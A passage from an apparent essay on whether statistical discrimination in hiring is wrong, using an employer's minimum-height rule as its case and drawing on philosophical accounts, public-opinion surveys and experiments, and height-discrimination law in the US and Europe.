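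Those people might not feel much better about it. In Phelps's model, an employer who rates an applicant at 74 when her true skill is 80 may have used all the information he had. Scholes suggests that once an employer knows about someone's strong work history, the group statistic is no longer relevant. But a work history, like a test score, is imperfect evidence, so the group average can still improve the prediction slightly. If the employer ought to ignore the group average, the reason must be moral, and Lippert-Rasmussen's definition does not provide one.

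Arneson calls the demand that we respond to everyone as a unique individual "hopeless". An employer wants to know how someone will behave on particular future days, and even that person's own record of absences is only statistical evidence of that. Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* considers the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. She concludes that, on any interpretation, the theory either misses some cases of wrongful stereotyping or does not properly explain why they are wrong. She does not think we have to drop the objection altogether, however.

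### Scholes on bundles of risk

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it can be acceptable not to treat someone as an individual. Scholes agrees. She argues that it is acceptable for insurers to treat their customers as bundles of risks, but that treating people this way in hiring is degrading.

She considers it a very negative way to see anyone, because it ignores what is distinctive about people and presents them as threats to reduce. But insurance can't work without seeing people this way. Customers know how insurers set prices and accept this in return for protection against sudden large costs. Being an insurance customer is also unlikely to be important to anyone's identity.

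Work is different in all these respects. Schools and colleges spend years preparing people for it, and strangers at a party soon ask each other what they do for a living. An applicant offers her achievements, such as a degree, and expects the employer to judge her on those, not on her height. Employers can hire without assessing applicants as sets of risks, and employers who do assess them this way often don't tell them.

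Scholes draws the contrast over consent too sharply. Many drivers are legally obliged to buy car insurance, so they cannot avoid the insurer's statistics by going without. Scholes mentions in a note that some American states where car insurance is compulsory have stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices. An employer could also print his height rule in the job advertisement. Applicants would then know about the rule, but those who need work would hardly have consented to it. How badly people need the thing on offer may matter more than consent.

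Scholes's description also fits the warehouse employer, who looks only at height, better than it fits the employer with twelve suitable candidates. That employer has already looked at the candidates' qualifications and experience, so he does not see the short ones simply as risks.

She worries especially about profiling that becomes accurate because people act on it. At one company in West Africa, British managers promoted African staff but expected little of them, so they took responsibilities away from the new posts. The staff then had no chance to prove the managers wrong. Even Lippert-Rasmussen, who mostly defends accurate statistical discrimination, makes an exception for cases like this. Something similar could happen to short employees if firms kept them out of the jobs in which people learn to manage others.

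Smokers can also complain that if an application form asks whether they smoke, they must give up smoking, lie, tell the truth and probably lose the job, or refuse to answer and probably lose it anyway. Employers already intrude on people's private lives by pressing them to keep their skills up to date and stay fit enough to work, but these demands relate directly to the job. Scholes argues that if profiling by habits became widespread, employers would gain far too much control over how people live. She imagines employers who have read that online social networks predict productivity and ask for the passwords to applicants' private pages.

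The choice principle gives smokers a weaker complaint because they can quit. Scholes argues that this ability to quit is what lets the employer put pressure on them. Even if pressure to stop smoking does people good, the argument would apply equally to an employer who had accurate statistics that counted against people who sing in choirs. The argument does not apply to height, because a short person cannot give up being short, so her complaint has to rest on the other parts of Scholes's case.

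Scholes claims that lawful statistical discrimination in hiring gives reason for moral concern, and she thinks other philosophers have been too quick to dismiss that concern. She does not claim to have shown that the practice is wrong. A full judgement would also have to consider the employer's position and the other ways he could hire, and she accepts that it might find the practice justified.

### Is height socially salient enough?

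On several of these accounts, a height rule is wrong only if height matters enough in society. On Hellman's account, history must have given the rule a demeaning meaning. Moreau's idea of subordination applies only to socially salient groups, as does a definition of discrimination that Lippert-Rasmussen has defended.

Height is more salient than eye colour but less so than race or sex. Taller people tend to earn more, and evidence from police stops suggests that height affects how officers treat Black men. In many other situations, hardly anyone notices height unless a person is very tall or very short. Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, asks why discrimination law protects sex, race and religion but not height or hair colour. Foran argues that a characteristic should be protected only if it is generally morally irrelevant and attracts widespread attitudes that treat people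 as unequal. Height seems to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second is a factual question, and the answer may vary between societies.

The warehouse's cut-off excludes a man of 174 cm, whom few people would call short, along with a man of 155 cm. If the rule is wrong because short people are a salient group, it may wrong only the shorter man, even though both men can do the job and are rejected for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an employer fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. The policy affects women more than men, but it is unclear whether a man who loses his job under it is also a victim of indirect sex discrimination.

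Hinsch thinks it is a mistake to require salience at all. If discrimination always targets people who are already disadvantaged across much of social life, it cannot explain how they became disadvantaged. The requirement also overlooks practices that seriously harm people in only one area of life. This seems right about height, because a rule that every warehouse adopted would do the same damage whether or not the people it excluded shared a history or identity. An employer can treat someone unfairly without salience, though salience can make the wrong more serious because the person is likely to meet it again elsewhere.

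Birth month is a useful comparison because it has almost no social importance. Suppose accurate records show that people born in August are slightly worse at warehouse work, and the employer rejects them all. Nobody looks down on people born in August, and the employer's rule does not demean them. But an able applicant born in August still loses a job because of a group average, and her complaint sounds much like the short applicant's. Anyone who thinks the two complaints are equally good must explain hers by the employer's failure to consider her interests or abilities, or by how often his rule is wrong.

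The table shows what each account likely implies about the conduct of a single employer who has accurate, carefully checked statistics, dislikes nobody, and rejects everyone in the group without looking further.

| Account | Being short | Smoking | Being born in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, with priority for the worse off | Wrong if the weighted losses exceed the gains | The same, but responsibility for smoking may reduce the weight | The same, but probably with no extra weight |
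| Hostility, prejudice or a false belief about moral worth | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Failure to weigh people's interests | Wrong if the employer ignored what applicants would lose | The same | The same |
| Demeaning social meaning | Possibly wrong, depending on the job | Probably not wrong | Not wrong |
| Subordination, lost deliberative freedom or denied basic goods | Probably not wrong unless other work is scarce | Probably not wrong unless other work is scarce | Probably not wrong unless other work is scarce |
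| Failure to treat people as individuals | Fails the test if other relevant information was reasonably available | The same | The same |
| Treating applicants as bundles of risks | A moral concern | A greater concern, because of the pressure on private life | A moral concern |
| Unreasonable burdens | Not discrimination by a lone employer, but unfair if the risk of error is too high | The same | The same |

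## What surveys and experiments find people object to

Philosophers usually judge examples like the applicant born in August by their own reactions. Surveys and experiments show how other people react to profiling. Many of these surveys are about insurance, where companies openly charge people according to statistics about groups.

Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults from an online panel about different ways of setting premiums. Respondents read one-sentence examples, such as a car insurer that bases the premium on the customer's postcode. They rated how far they agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), that the practice was fair, that policyholders could influence the premium, and that the practice was logical. The table gives some of the average ratings.

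| Basis of the premium | Fair | Policyholder can influence it | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour, from a tracker in the car | 3.30 | 3.69 | 3.22 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.27 |
| Age | 2.76 | 2.35 | 2.98 |
| Top speed of the car | 2.30 | 2.61 | 2.29 |
| Postcode | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
| Daily steps (life insurance) | 2.07 | 2.81 | 2.06 |
| Gender | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
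| Odd or even house number | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.37 |

Only the tracker and the price of the car scored above the neutral point of 3 for fairness. (The article's text names top speed instead of price, but the figures in its appendix show that it was price.)

Respondents who rated influence higher also tended to rate fairness higher. Those whose influence rating was one standard deviation above average had, on average, a fairness rating about 0.73 standard deviations above average (regression coefficient β = 0.732). Influence accounted for 54% of the variation in fairness (R² = 0.54). Perceived logic was even more strongly associated with fairness (β = 0.915, R² = 0.84).

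Respondents evidently did not think a premium was fair just because it depended on something people chose. Drivers choose both the price and the colour of their car, but respondents thought it roughly fair to base premiums on price and very unfair to base them on colour. They rated premiums based on age more than a full point fairer than those based on colour, although nobody chooses their age. They still rated age slightly unfair, so they may have held the lack of choice against it.

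In another survey question, a life insurer gave a discount to customers who walked more than 10,000 steps a day. Although the price depended on behaviour, respondents rated this about as unfair as charging by postcode. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that people may have thought of customers with bad legs or busy lives, or of exercise such as strength training that a step counter hardly registers.

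Unlike these premiums, a height rule in hiring excludes people altogether. The survey also covered insurance that only one group can buy, such as car insurance for family doctors. Respondents rated eleven such policies, including ones for lawyers, hairdressers and unemployed people, and the average ratings all fell between 1.78 and 1.88. Perhaps people object to exclusion itself, whoever benefits. If so, they might dislike an employer's height rule more than a life insurer's slightly higher price for short men.

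### Why these correlations do not show cause

The same people rated influence, logic and fairness in one sitting. Someone who dislikes a practice may give it low ratings on every question, and the answers would then correlate even if influence had no effect on anyone's view of fairness.

The ratings for age and colour suggest that some respondents used the influence question to express disapproval. On average, respondents thought policyholders had slightly more influence over a premium based on age (2.35) than over one based on the colour of their car (2.22). That is hard to take literally, because drivers can buy a car in another colour but can't change their age. Some respondents may have been thinking of young drivers, whose premiums fall as they age, but others were probably objecting to pricing by colour.

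The correlation with logic is open to a similar doubt, because the questions about fairness and logic may have measured nearly the same thing. Their averages in the table never differ by more than 0.22, and people often call a policy logical when they mean it seems reasonable.

Each regression also appears to use one overall score per person, so it compares people who gave high ratings with people who gave low ones. A general trust in insurers, or a habit of ticking "agree", could therefore produce the result. But comparing practices instead of people shows a similar pattern. Across eleven kinds of pricing in the appendix by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, the average fairness rating correlates at about 0.88 with the average rating for influence and 0.99 with the average rating for logic.

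Neither regression includes both influence and logic, so neither can show whether influence still matters when two practices seem equally logical. To find out whether influence affects judgements of fairness, researchers would have to vary it at random, for example by telling a random half of respondents that customers could easily change the characteristic.

### American views of insurers and lenders

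The Dutch respondents may have called some practices illogical because they doubted that the characteristic predicted anything. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, largely dealt with this problem by telling respondents that every type of information was statistically predictive. In the 2019 survey, 1,095 people, weighted to represent American adults, rated 16 types of data for predicting car insurance claims and 16 for predicting late loan repayment.

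Most respondents did not think a statistical link was enough to make a practice fair. About 75% thought it fair for car insurers to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought the same of lenders. The pattern was reversed for credit reports, with 68% accepting their use by lenders and 36% by car insurers. Control cannot explain the difference, because people have as much control over their speeding when they apply for a loan as when they buy car insurance.

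People did not reliably accept data about behaviour either. The websites people visit, their social media activity and their grocery purchases ranked lowest in both markets, alongside race and sex. Smoking, which Kiviat included for lending, ranked considerably higher. Half of the respondents thought it fair for a car insurer to record how sharply someone brakes and turns, but only about 30% accepted data on where or when they drive, even though the same device would collect both.

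Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings. Those who thought a practice fair mostly said the data were related to the outcome. A few referred to the statistics, but many more gave a reason that made sense to them, for example that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Some reasons were about character, such as one respondent's view that people who are responsible with credit are likely to be responsible drivers.

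People who thought a practice unfair often said that the data lumped together people who were morally different. A driver out at 3 a.m. may be coming home from a bar or going to a second job. Someone who has moved several times may have been evicted, or may have moved for work or to be near family. Some respondents mentioned control, pointing out that medical bills can damage a credit score and rising rents can force people to move. Kiviat concludes that people object to groups that combine people who deserve different treatment, rather than to grouping itself.

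This complaint is narrower than the demand to be treated as an individual, and it fits the warehouse example well. The employer rejects 250 able people along with 250 who can't do the job, but keeps 200 taller people who can't do it either.

Dixon and Anderson's survey for the research organisation RAND, *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance* (2024), provides stronger evidence that control matters. Americans were more willing to accept a risk factor if people had more control over it and if the behaviour was directly relevant to the risk. Roughly two-thirds supported higher premiums for homes at greater risk of flooding, according to Claims Journal (2024). BenefitsPRO (2024) reports that, in a sample of 867 adults, fewer than 30% supported basing health insurance premiums on gender, age, race, earlier health problems or genetic traits.

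Earlier illness is plainly relevant to medical costs, so respondents can't have rejected its use because it seemed illogical. They may have rejected it because people don't choose to be ill. Claims Journal reports that respondents were willing to pay more to subsidise people at higher risk only when they believed those people couldn't control the risk. But health insurance also protects something different from flood insurance, and people might want everyone to be able to afford medical care, including those who made themselves ill.

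In an insurance industry survey, the Insurance Research Council's *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors*, majorities of respondents considered 11 of 14 car insurance factors fair, led by traffic convictions at 85%. The three without majority support were education (45%), gender (42%) and marital status (41%). People have a good deal of choice about whether to marry and some choice about how long to study, but neither factor had much more support than gender. Respondents preferred factors about the car or the home to those about the person.

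The industry's figures are more favourable to insurers than Kiviat's. For example, 75% of the council's respondents accepted the use of driving data from trackers, while 50% of Kiviat's accepted the use of data on how people drive. The way the answers were counted may explain part of the difference. Kiviat's respondents could answer that a practice was neither fair nor unfair, while the council divides its results into "fair" and "not fair" and leaves out people who didn't know.

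### An earlier study of bail decisions

In 2018, before any of these surveys appeared, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about relevance in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps judges decide which defendants to release on bail. Respondents rated the fairness of using each of ten kinds of information that the tool uses, from current charges to school grades.

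They also rated each kind of information on eight properties:

- how reliably someone could assess it
- how relevant it was to the decision
- how private it was
- whether a person could change it by choice, which the researchers called volitionality
- whether it could cause the defendant to breach bail
- whether using it could create a vicious cycle
- whether using it could harm legally protected groups
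- whether belonging to such a group could cause it

A single statistical model included all eight properties and estimated the role of each with the others held constant. Each extra point for relevance on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgement by 2.47, while each extra point for volitionality multiplied them by 1.18. Moving from the bottom of the volitionality scale to the top would multiply the odds by about 2.7, only slightly more than one extra point for relevance.

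Volitionality might have mattered more if respondents had been asked whether people are responsible for acquiring a characteristic, instead of whether they can change it. Defendants can't choose to erase their criminal records, but 94% of the smaller of the two samples thought it fair to use a defendant's own record. Only 26% thought it fair to use the records of family and friends. Responsibility could explain much of that gap, although relevance could too.

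The model predicted nearly 90% of people's fairness judgements from their ratings of the eight properties. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues inferred that people reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree about the facts, such as whether someone's living situation causes them to breach bail. Respondents also disagreed considerably about which characteristics people can change.

Kiviat later compared insurers and lenders and showed that relevance depends strongly on the decision. The free-text answers helped explain what people mean by relevance. All of these surveys measured opinions about characteristics as they are, but experiments can change one feature of a case and keep the rest the same.

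### Condemning a judgement one also makes

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Most (93%) said the two were equally likely. They then read about someone who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated that person's statement an average of 2.28 out of 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was.

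The statement was statistically correct. More doctors are men than women, and nurses perform some minor surgery, so performing surgery does not prove that someone is a doctor. Suppose that one of two colleagues, a man and a woman, is a doctor and the other is a nurse, that the man has a two-thirds chance of being the doctor, and that doctors are twice as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man performs surgery, the probability that he is the doctor rises from two-thirds to 80%. If the woman does, the probability that she is the doctor rises from one-third to 50%.

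Other participants made the same kind of judgement when asked for probabilities. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery put his chance of being the doctor at 86% on average, and those who learned it about the woman put hers at 78%. In a further study, 348 people made a similar judgement about pilots and then evaluated the person who had made the statement about doctors. Even those who judged that person most harshly had rated a man who talked to air traffic control as more likely to be a pilot than a woman who did so, by an estimated 92% to 81%.

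This could be hypocrisy, but Cao and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought someone who volunteers such a statement is more likely to be sexist than to be making a neutral statistical point. If so, they were criticising the speaker's probable motive, which they had themselves inferred statistically. An employer who announces that short people are worse workers might raise the same suspicion of prejudice, even if his figures are correct.

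People reacted much less strongly to the same inference about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. At least a third agreed with it, and ratings of the speaker were close to neutral. Nobody in any of the examples had chosen their sex, so lack of choice can't explain why the statement about doctors caused more offence. The accuracy of the statistic doesn't explain it either, since men make up similar proportions of butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that the profession's status and the strength of social norms about equality in it may matter. Hellman's idea that the meaning of an act depends on its social setting fits this result better than the choice principle does.

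### Dislike, statistics and merit

Kuhn and Osaki (2022), in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, found no sign that the public draws the sharp line scholars do between taste-based and statistical discrimination. They gave 642 Americans short stories about an employer choosing between a Black and a White applicant of equal quality. In every story, he hired the applicant of his own race. They randomly varied his reason and the race of the applicant he rejected.

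In the taste-based stories, the employer either disliked dealing with people of the other race or was giving in to customers who did. In the statistical stories, he believed one group was less productive, relying either on hearsay or on figures from a substantial sample of other employers. On a scale from −3 (very unfair) to 3 (very fair), respondents rated the two kinds of discrimination almost identically. But they rated the employer who acted on his own dislike or on hearsay about 0.9 points lower than the one who gave in to his customers or relied on the sample figures.

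The hearsay result supports Arneson's view that employers need to take care over what they believe. An employer who half remembers an article about height would presumably be rated worse than one who had studied the evidence. The lack of a difference between dislike and statistics is harder to interpret, because the result depends on whether the stories about dislike were as severe, for their kind, as the stories about statistics. Kuhn and Osaki tried to match them but accept that they could not check this independently.

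A newer experiment with real money had a very different result. In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) had workers copy lines of characters, then asked British adults to decide which workers should receive a £2 bonus. Including follow-up experiments, 3,537 people took part and made over 60,000 decisions. In a typical decision, the participant had six bonuses to give to 12 workers, six from each of two groups, such as men and women. Participants could see how much work each group had done, but not how much each worker had done. They could choose how many bonuses went to each group or leave it to a random draw.

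When two groups had done equal amounts of work, 89% to 95% of participants treated them equally, depending on whether the groups differed by sex, ethnicity or LGBTQ+ status. When one group had done more work on average, only 37% to 50% opposed favouring it. Between 39% and 58% of participants gave more bonuses to the more productive group, even though the participants gained nothing by doing so.

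| | Groups equally productive | One group more productive on average |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to discrimination when it brought them no money | 89% to 95% | 37% to 50% |
| Refused to discriminate when it would have paid them | 75% | 32% |

The participants who favoured the more productive group seem to have cared about merit. Suppose four of the six women in a pool worked hard, but only three of the six men did. If all six bonuses go to the women, four hard workers get one. If three go to each group at random, an average of 3.5 hard workers get one. Favouring the women therefore rewards more of the people who deserve it, but guarantees that the three hard-working men get nothing.

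Gagnon and Nosenzo call this a paradox of meritocracy, because a concern for merit leads people to reject discrimination when groups are equally productive and support it when they are not. They also note that their experiment differs in several ways from the research by Kuhn and his colleagues, who used imaginary cases and defined taste as a wish to avoid contact with a group. Participants who hand out bonuses may also think differently from people who judge an employer, because the bonus rewards work already done and giving it to the wrong person doesn't deprive anyone of a job.

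### Choice and height

None of these studies included questions about height, and none randomly varied whether a characteristic was one people had chosen. Weinzierl's surveys were about taxes, not employers.

An experiment could test whether choice matters when relevance is the same, which the Dutch survey could not do. Participants would read about the warehouse, with the same 60% and 50% success rates in every version. The employer could reject everyone with an old knee injury, and participants would learn that the applicant got hers either in a dangerous sport or in a car crash that was someone else's fault. This would be better than comparing the rejection of short applicants with the rejection of smokers, because height and smoking differ in many ways besides choice. The researchers could also vary whether the employer has a plausible explanation for the statistics.

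### What public opinion can show

Surveys can test a philosopher's claim that a theory captures what most people think. According to *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?* (2025), which tests such claims with an experiment, defenders of both the harm account and the disrespect account believe that ordinary moral opinion partly supports them. Sommer (2026), in *X-phi and conceptual analysis in political theory*, presents this approach, known as experimental philosophy, as an alternative or supplement to theorists relying on their own intuitions.

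Some of this research concerns what people mean by "discrimination". Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues (2024), in *What is the folk concept of discrimination?*, tested whether people think discrimination requires that someone else was treated better, and had mixed results. The answer matters to moral theory because, if an employer can discriminate against someone without treating anyone else better, the wrong can't consist in treating people as unequals. CEPDISC (2024), a Danish research centre, reports an experiment by Simone Sommer Degn in which Americans accepted that members of a minority can discriminate against members of a majority. This counts against defining discrimination as something that happens only to disadvantaged groups, at least if the definition is meant to follow ordinary usage.

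The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies like these as data for testing moral theories. Such data can count against a theory, but a theorist may have good reason to keep the theory and reject the public's view. The encyclopedia also lists recent work by Ida Bruun Nørregaard, whose dissertation, *Accurate, Efficient, and Immoral?* (2025), is about discrimination motivated by statistics.

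Majorities can be wrong, and their views change. Kiviat notes that people once accepted paying married men more because they had families to support. In Kuhn and Osaki's experiment, the average respondent did not think it unfair to reject an equally qualified applicant because of race if the employer had good statistics. Few philosophers would change their view of racial discrimination because of this finding. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues think that lawmakers shouldn't ban everything people dislike, since many people dislike taxes, and that majority approval doesn't make a practice morally acceptable.

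People's actions may also differ from their stated views. A person who calls step-counter insurance unfair might still buy it to save money, which Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call a possible "fairness paradox". That person could still be sincere, since people can take a discount under a system they would rather not have. People's interests may shape their opinions too. Dixon and Anderson found that men, older people, White people and those with higher household incomes were more in favour of linking premiums to risk.

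If Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are right that people mostly disagree about facts, some disputes about profiling could be settled without a moral argument. Two people who disagree about a height rule might agree once they know how well height predicts performance in that job. But such evidence would not settle every dispute, because many of Kiviat's respondents still objected after being told that the data were predictive.

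The public differs most clearly from the philosophers in demanding a link that makes sense. Hinsch does not require a characteristic to cause good work, but the public seems to want at least a plausible explanation. This demand has some merit, because a correlation that nobody can explain is more likely to be an accident and is harder for the people it affects to challenge. But a plausible explanation can also be a stereotype. Most people could think of a reason why tall applicants might do better in a warehouse, but few could think of one for people born in August. They would probably judge the August rule more harshly, even if the two rules were equally accurate and excluded the same number of able people.

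Social salience is another point of conflict. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) examines the wrong of treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups. Owners of red cars and people with odd house numbers are not socially salient groups, but Dutch respondents thought charging by these characteristics was even less fair than charging by gender. Lippert-Rasmussen could reasonably reply that a practice can be unfair without being wrongful discrimination.

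The bonus experiment seems to conflict with Mogensen's argument from desert. He thinks it is pro tanto wrong to judge people's merit by a characteristic they are not responsible for, but around half of the participants did roughly that, apparently to reward merit. Some of them might accept that they wronged the hard workers in the less productive group, but think it would have been worse to reward fewer hard workers overall. Their choices would then be compatible with Mogensen's principle, but they were not asked whether they thought this.

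## How statutes and courts treat height, and whether the law is a moral guide

Legislators and judges have to decide what should be done about a practice, while survey respondents only have to say whether it is fair. In most places, legislators and judges have left employers free to choose staff by height. Their decisions could still be a better moral guide than a survey, because legislatures hold hearings and courts listen to both sides.

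### Places that protect height

Michigan is the only American state that prohibits height discrimination. The Michigan Legislature's *Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act* (1976), in force since March 1977, forbids employers to reject applicants or pay workers less because of their height. With some exceptions, employers may not ask applicants how tall they are or advertise for tall staff. Jobseekers may not state their own height in an advertisement either.

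An employer may still use height if it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it. The employer can ask the state's civil rights commission for an exemption in advance, or go ahead without one and prove the need if somebody complains. The same exception covers age, sex and religion, but not race. This exception would presumably help the employer whose workers must reach a fixed control, but probably not the warehouse, because a business that can operate with 55 able workers in every hundred does not need 60.

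The opening of the Act lists height among the grounds on which people have a right to equal treatment in work, housing and public services, but the sections that forbid particular conduct mention height only in connection with work. The Act therefore does not forbid a life insurer to charge short men more, or a police officer to stop a man for being tall.

New York City added height and weight to the characteristics protected by its human rights law in 2023. The law covers employment, housing and public accommodations (businesses and services open to the public), according to Greenberg Traurig's *Could New Jersey Soon Offer Height and Weight Protections*. Pospis Law's *NYC Council Enacts Law to Prevent Discrimination Based on Height & Weight* (2023) describes the exceptions. An employer may consider height where another law requires it or where the city's human rights commission permits it.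 The commission can permit it if a person's height may prevent them from performing an essential part of the job and no alternative is available, or if the business reasonably needs to consider height for its normal operation. Under the first test, an employer could not reject a short applicant if providing a step would solve the problem.

Minneapolis followed on 1 August 2025. According to the National Law Review, its ordinance covers how tall a person seems as well as their measured height. Akerman's *New Jersey's Proposed Ban on Height and Weight Discrimination* lists several other American cities with laws on physical appearance or body size, including San Francisco and Madison. The Australian state of Victoria prohibits discrimination based on physical features, including height.

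New Jersey may become the second state. Its Senate passed a height and weight bill by 24 votes to 14 in February 2026, and a matching bill went to the Assembly's judiciary committee in March. LegiScan's *NJ A4563* (2026), which tracks the Assembly bill, records no later action. LegiList's *A 1858* (2025) shows that a similar bill in New York State was still in committee in April 2026. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act providing increased protections from harassment and discrimination* (2025) covers height alone, and the committee considering it scheduled a hearing for November 2025.

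### Height rules as sex discrimination

Where no law protects height, an applicant who loses a job over it can usually win only by showing that the rule disadvantages one sex. The leading American case is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate in correctional psychology, applied to be a guard in Alabama's prisons. State law required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds, and she was too light. The Supreme Court considered how many American adults the requirements would exclude:

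| Requirement | Women excluded | Men excluded |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 feet 2 inches | 33.29% | 1.28% |
| At least 120 pounds | 22.29% | 2.35% |
| Both | 41.13% | Less than 1% |

The last figure for men can't be right, because the weight requirement alone excluded more than 2% of them. But the two requirements together excluded at most about 3.6% of men, less than a tenth of the figure for women.

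Alabama argued that guards needed to be strong and that height and weight indicated strength, but it had produced no evidence of how closely height and weight were related to strength. The Court held the requirements unlawful and observed that a state that wanted strong guards could test applicants' strength directly.

In the same ruling, the Court let Alabama keep women out of many guard jobs in its maximum-security prisons for men. It reasoned that prisoners might assault a guard because she was a woman, which would endanger security. The justices had rejected height as an unproven sign of strength, but most of them accepted sex as a sign that a guard would be less able to keep order. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented from this part, arguing that the state should punish prisoners who attacked guards instead of denying women jobs.

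The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a similar case, *Kalliri*, in 2017. Greece required everyone entering its police academy to be at least 1.70 m tall, and Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 m. The Greek court had found that the rule excluded far more women than men. Greece argued that police officers must be physically capable. The EU court accepted that aim, but pointed out that some police work, such as directing traffic, does not seem to need much strength. It also doubted that physical ability depends on a minimum height. Until 2003 the Greek police had accepted women of 1.65 m. The court indicated that the rule was unjustified, since specific tests of ability would exclude fewer women, but left the final decision to the Greek court.

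The warehouse's rule would exclude a larger share of women than either of these. Roughly half of American men and about 3% of American women are at least 175 cm tall. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection method is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The women's pass rate here is about 6% of the men's, compared with about 60% in Rawlinson's case.

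Suppose the warehouse instead set separate minimum heights of 175 cm for men and 161 cm for women. Each rule would exclude about half of the sex it applied to, so neither sex would do noticeably worse, though the employer might still face a claim for treating men and women differently. An able man of 174 cm would still be excluded. He could never complain of sex discrimination, even though the original rule excluded him for the same reason it excluded able women below the minimum. Courts do not always accept separate minimums either. In 2022, Spain's Supreme Court ruled against the national police's minimum height for female recruits, even though it was lower than the men's, because height requirements had to reflect the average height of each sex.

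### What makes discrimination indirect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches to explain how indirect and direct discrimination differ. Suppose he fires a woman of 5 feet 6 inches without considering her sex. If discrimination "because of" a trait means the trait was among the employer's reasons, he has discriminated against her for her height but not for her sex. But "because of" can also refer to whatever explains the disadvantage. Women are less likely than men to reach 5 feet 10 inches, so her sex helps explain why she lost her job.

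The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination does not depend on the employer's intent. An employer who wants to exclude women can use a height rule to hide that purpose, which makes the indirect discrimination intentional. Someone with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without meaning to. If every woman were under 5 feet 10 inches and every man over it, the height rule would not mention women but would pick out exactly the same people as a rule against them, so it would fall awkwardly between direct and indirect discrimination.

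Some philosophers deny that indirect discrimination is really discrimination. Eidelson argues that if effects alone made a policy discriminatory, a government that failed to increase school funding would be discriminating against every disadvantaged group whose children suffered as a result. He still sees good reasons to prohibit rules like the 5-foot-10 policy, because employers have power over people's opportunities and the law can make them open those opportunities to more people. Others have suggested that lawmakers gain public support by calling such rules discrimination, since the word carries moral force. On these views, a court can rightly strike down a height rule even if the employer did nothing wrong by adopting it.

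Moreau disagrees, and compares indirect discrimination to negligence. An employer who fails to consider how a rule will affect some people does not treat their interests as equal to his own. Alabama's conduct fits this description, since the state excluded a third of women by height without checking whether the exclusion served its purpose. Hellman instead argues that indirect discrimination compounds an earlier injustice. Her explanation doesn't fit the height difference between men and women, because no injustice made women shorter on average. It applies better to people who are short because they were malnourished as children. A height rule adds to what they have already suffered, but the law on indirect sex discrimination gives them no claim unless they can also show that the rule disadvantages their sex.

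### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff to close the remaining complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations against practices with unjustified racial effects in federally funded programmes.

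An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a woman in Rawlinson's position can still sue. An employer whose rule excludes far more women than men must show that the rule is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. But she is more likely to have to find and pay a lawyer herself.

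Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Miletich reports in *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature* that a bill to add disparate impact to the Illinois Human Rights Act was awaiting the governor's signature in July 2026.

The executive order changed how the law was enforced, but it did not make a height rule for prison guards any fairer. Supporters and opponents of the order could disagree about whether the government had corrected a mistake or made one, but the change in enforcement is not evidence about whether the rule wrongs anyone.

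### Two theories of what belongs on the list

Legislatures might have had a good reason to leave height out. Foran offers one in his two conditions for protection: the characteristic is usually morally irrelevant, and it attracts widespread "inequality-laden attitudes". A person can have such an attitude, and so fail to treat others as moral equals, without consciously believing that anyone is inferior.

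The first condition is about morality, so a characteristic can meet it even if it affects profits. If a shop's customers are racist, the race of its staff affects sales, but race gives the owner no reason to care less about a Black applicant's interests. Foran counts height as generally morally irrelevant. Height matters in some jobs, as disability does, and he thinks exceptions can deal with those cases.

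Hair colour is not on the list because it fails the second condition. Foran thinks too few people look down on redheads to justify a law. Height is a closer case, because jokes about short men are common and many people associate height with authority, but most men of 174 cm probably go through life without anyone treating them as inferior. Foran says courts need sociological evidence to decide borderline cases like this. The wage gap is not enough evidence, since it could come from childhood health or adolescent experience instead of contempt.

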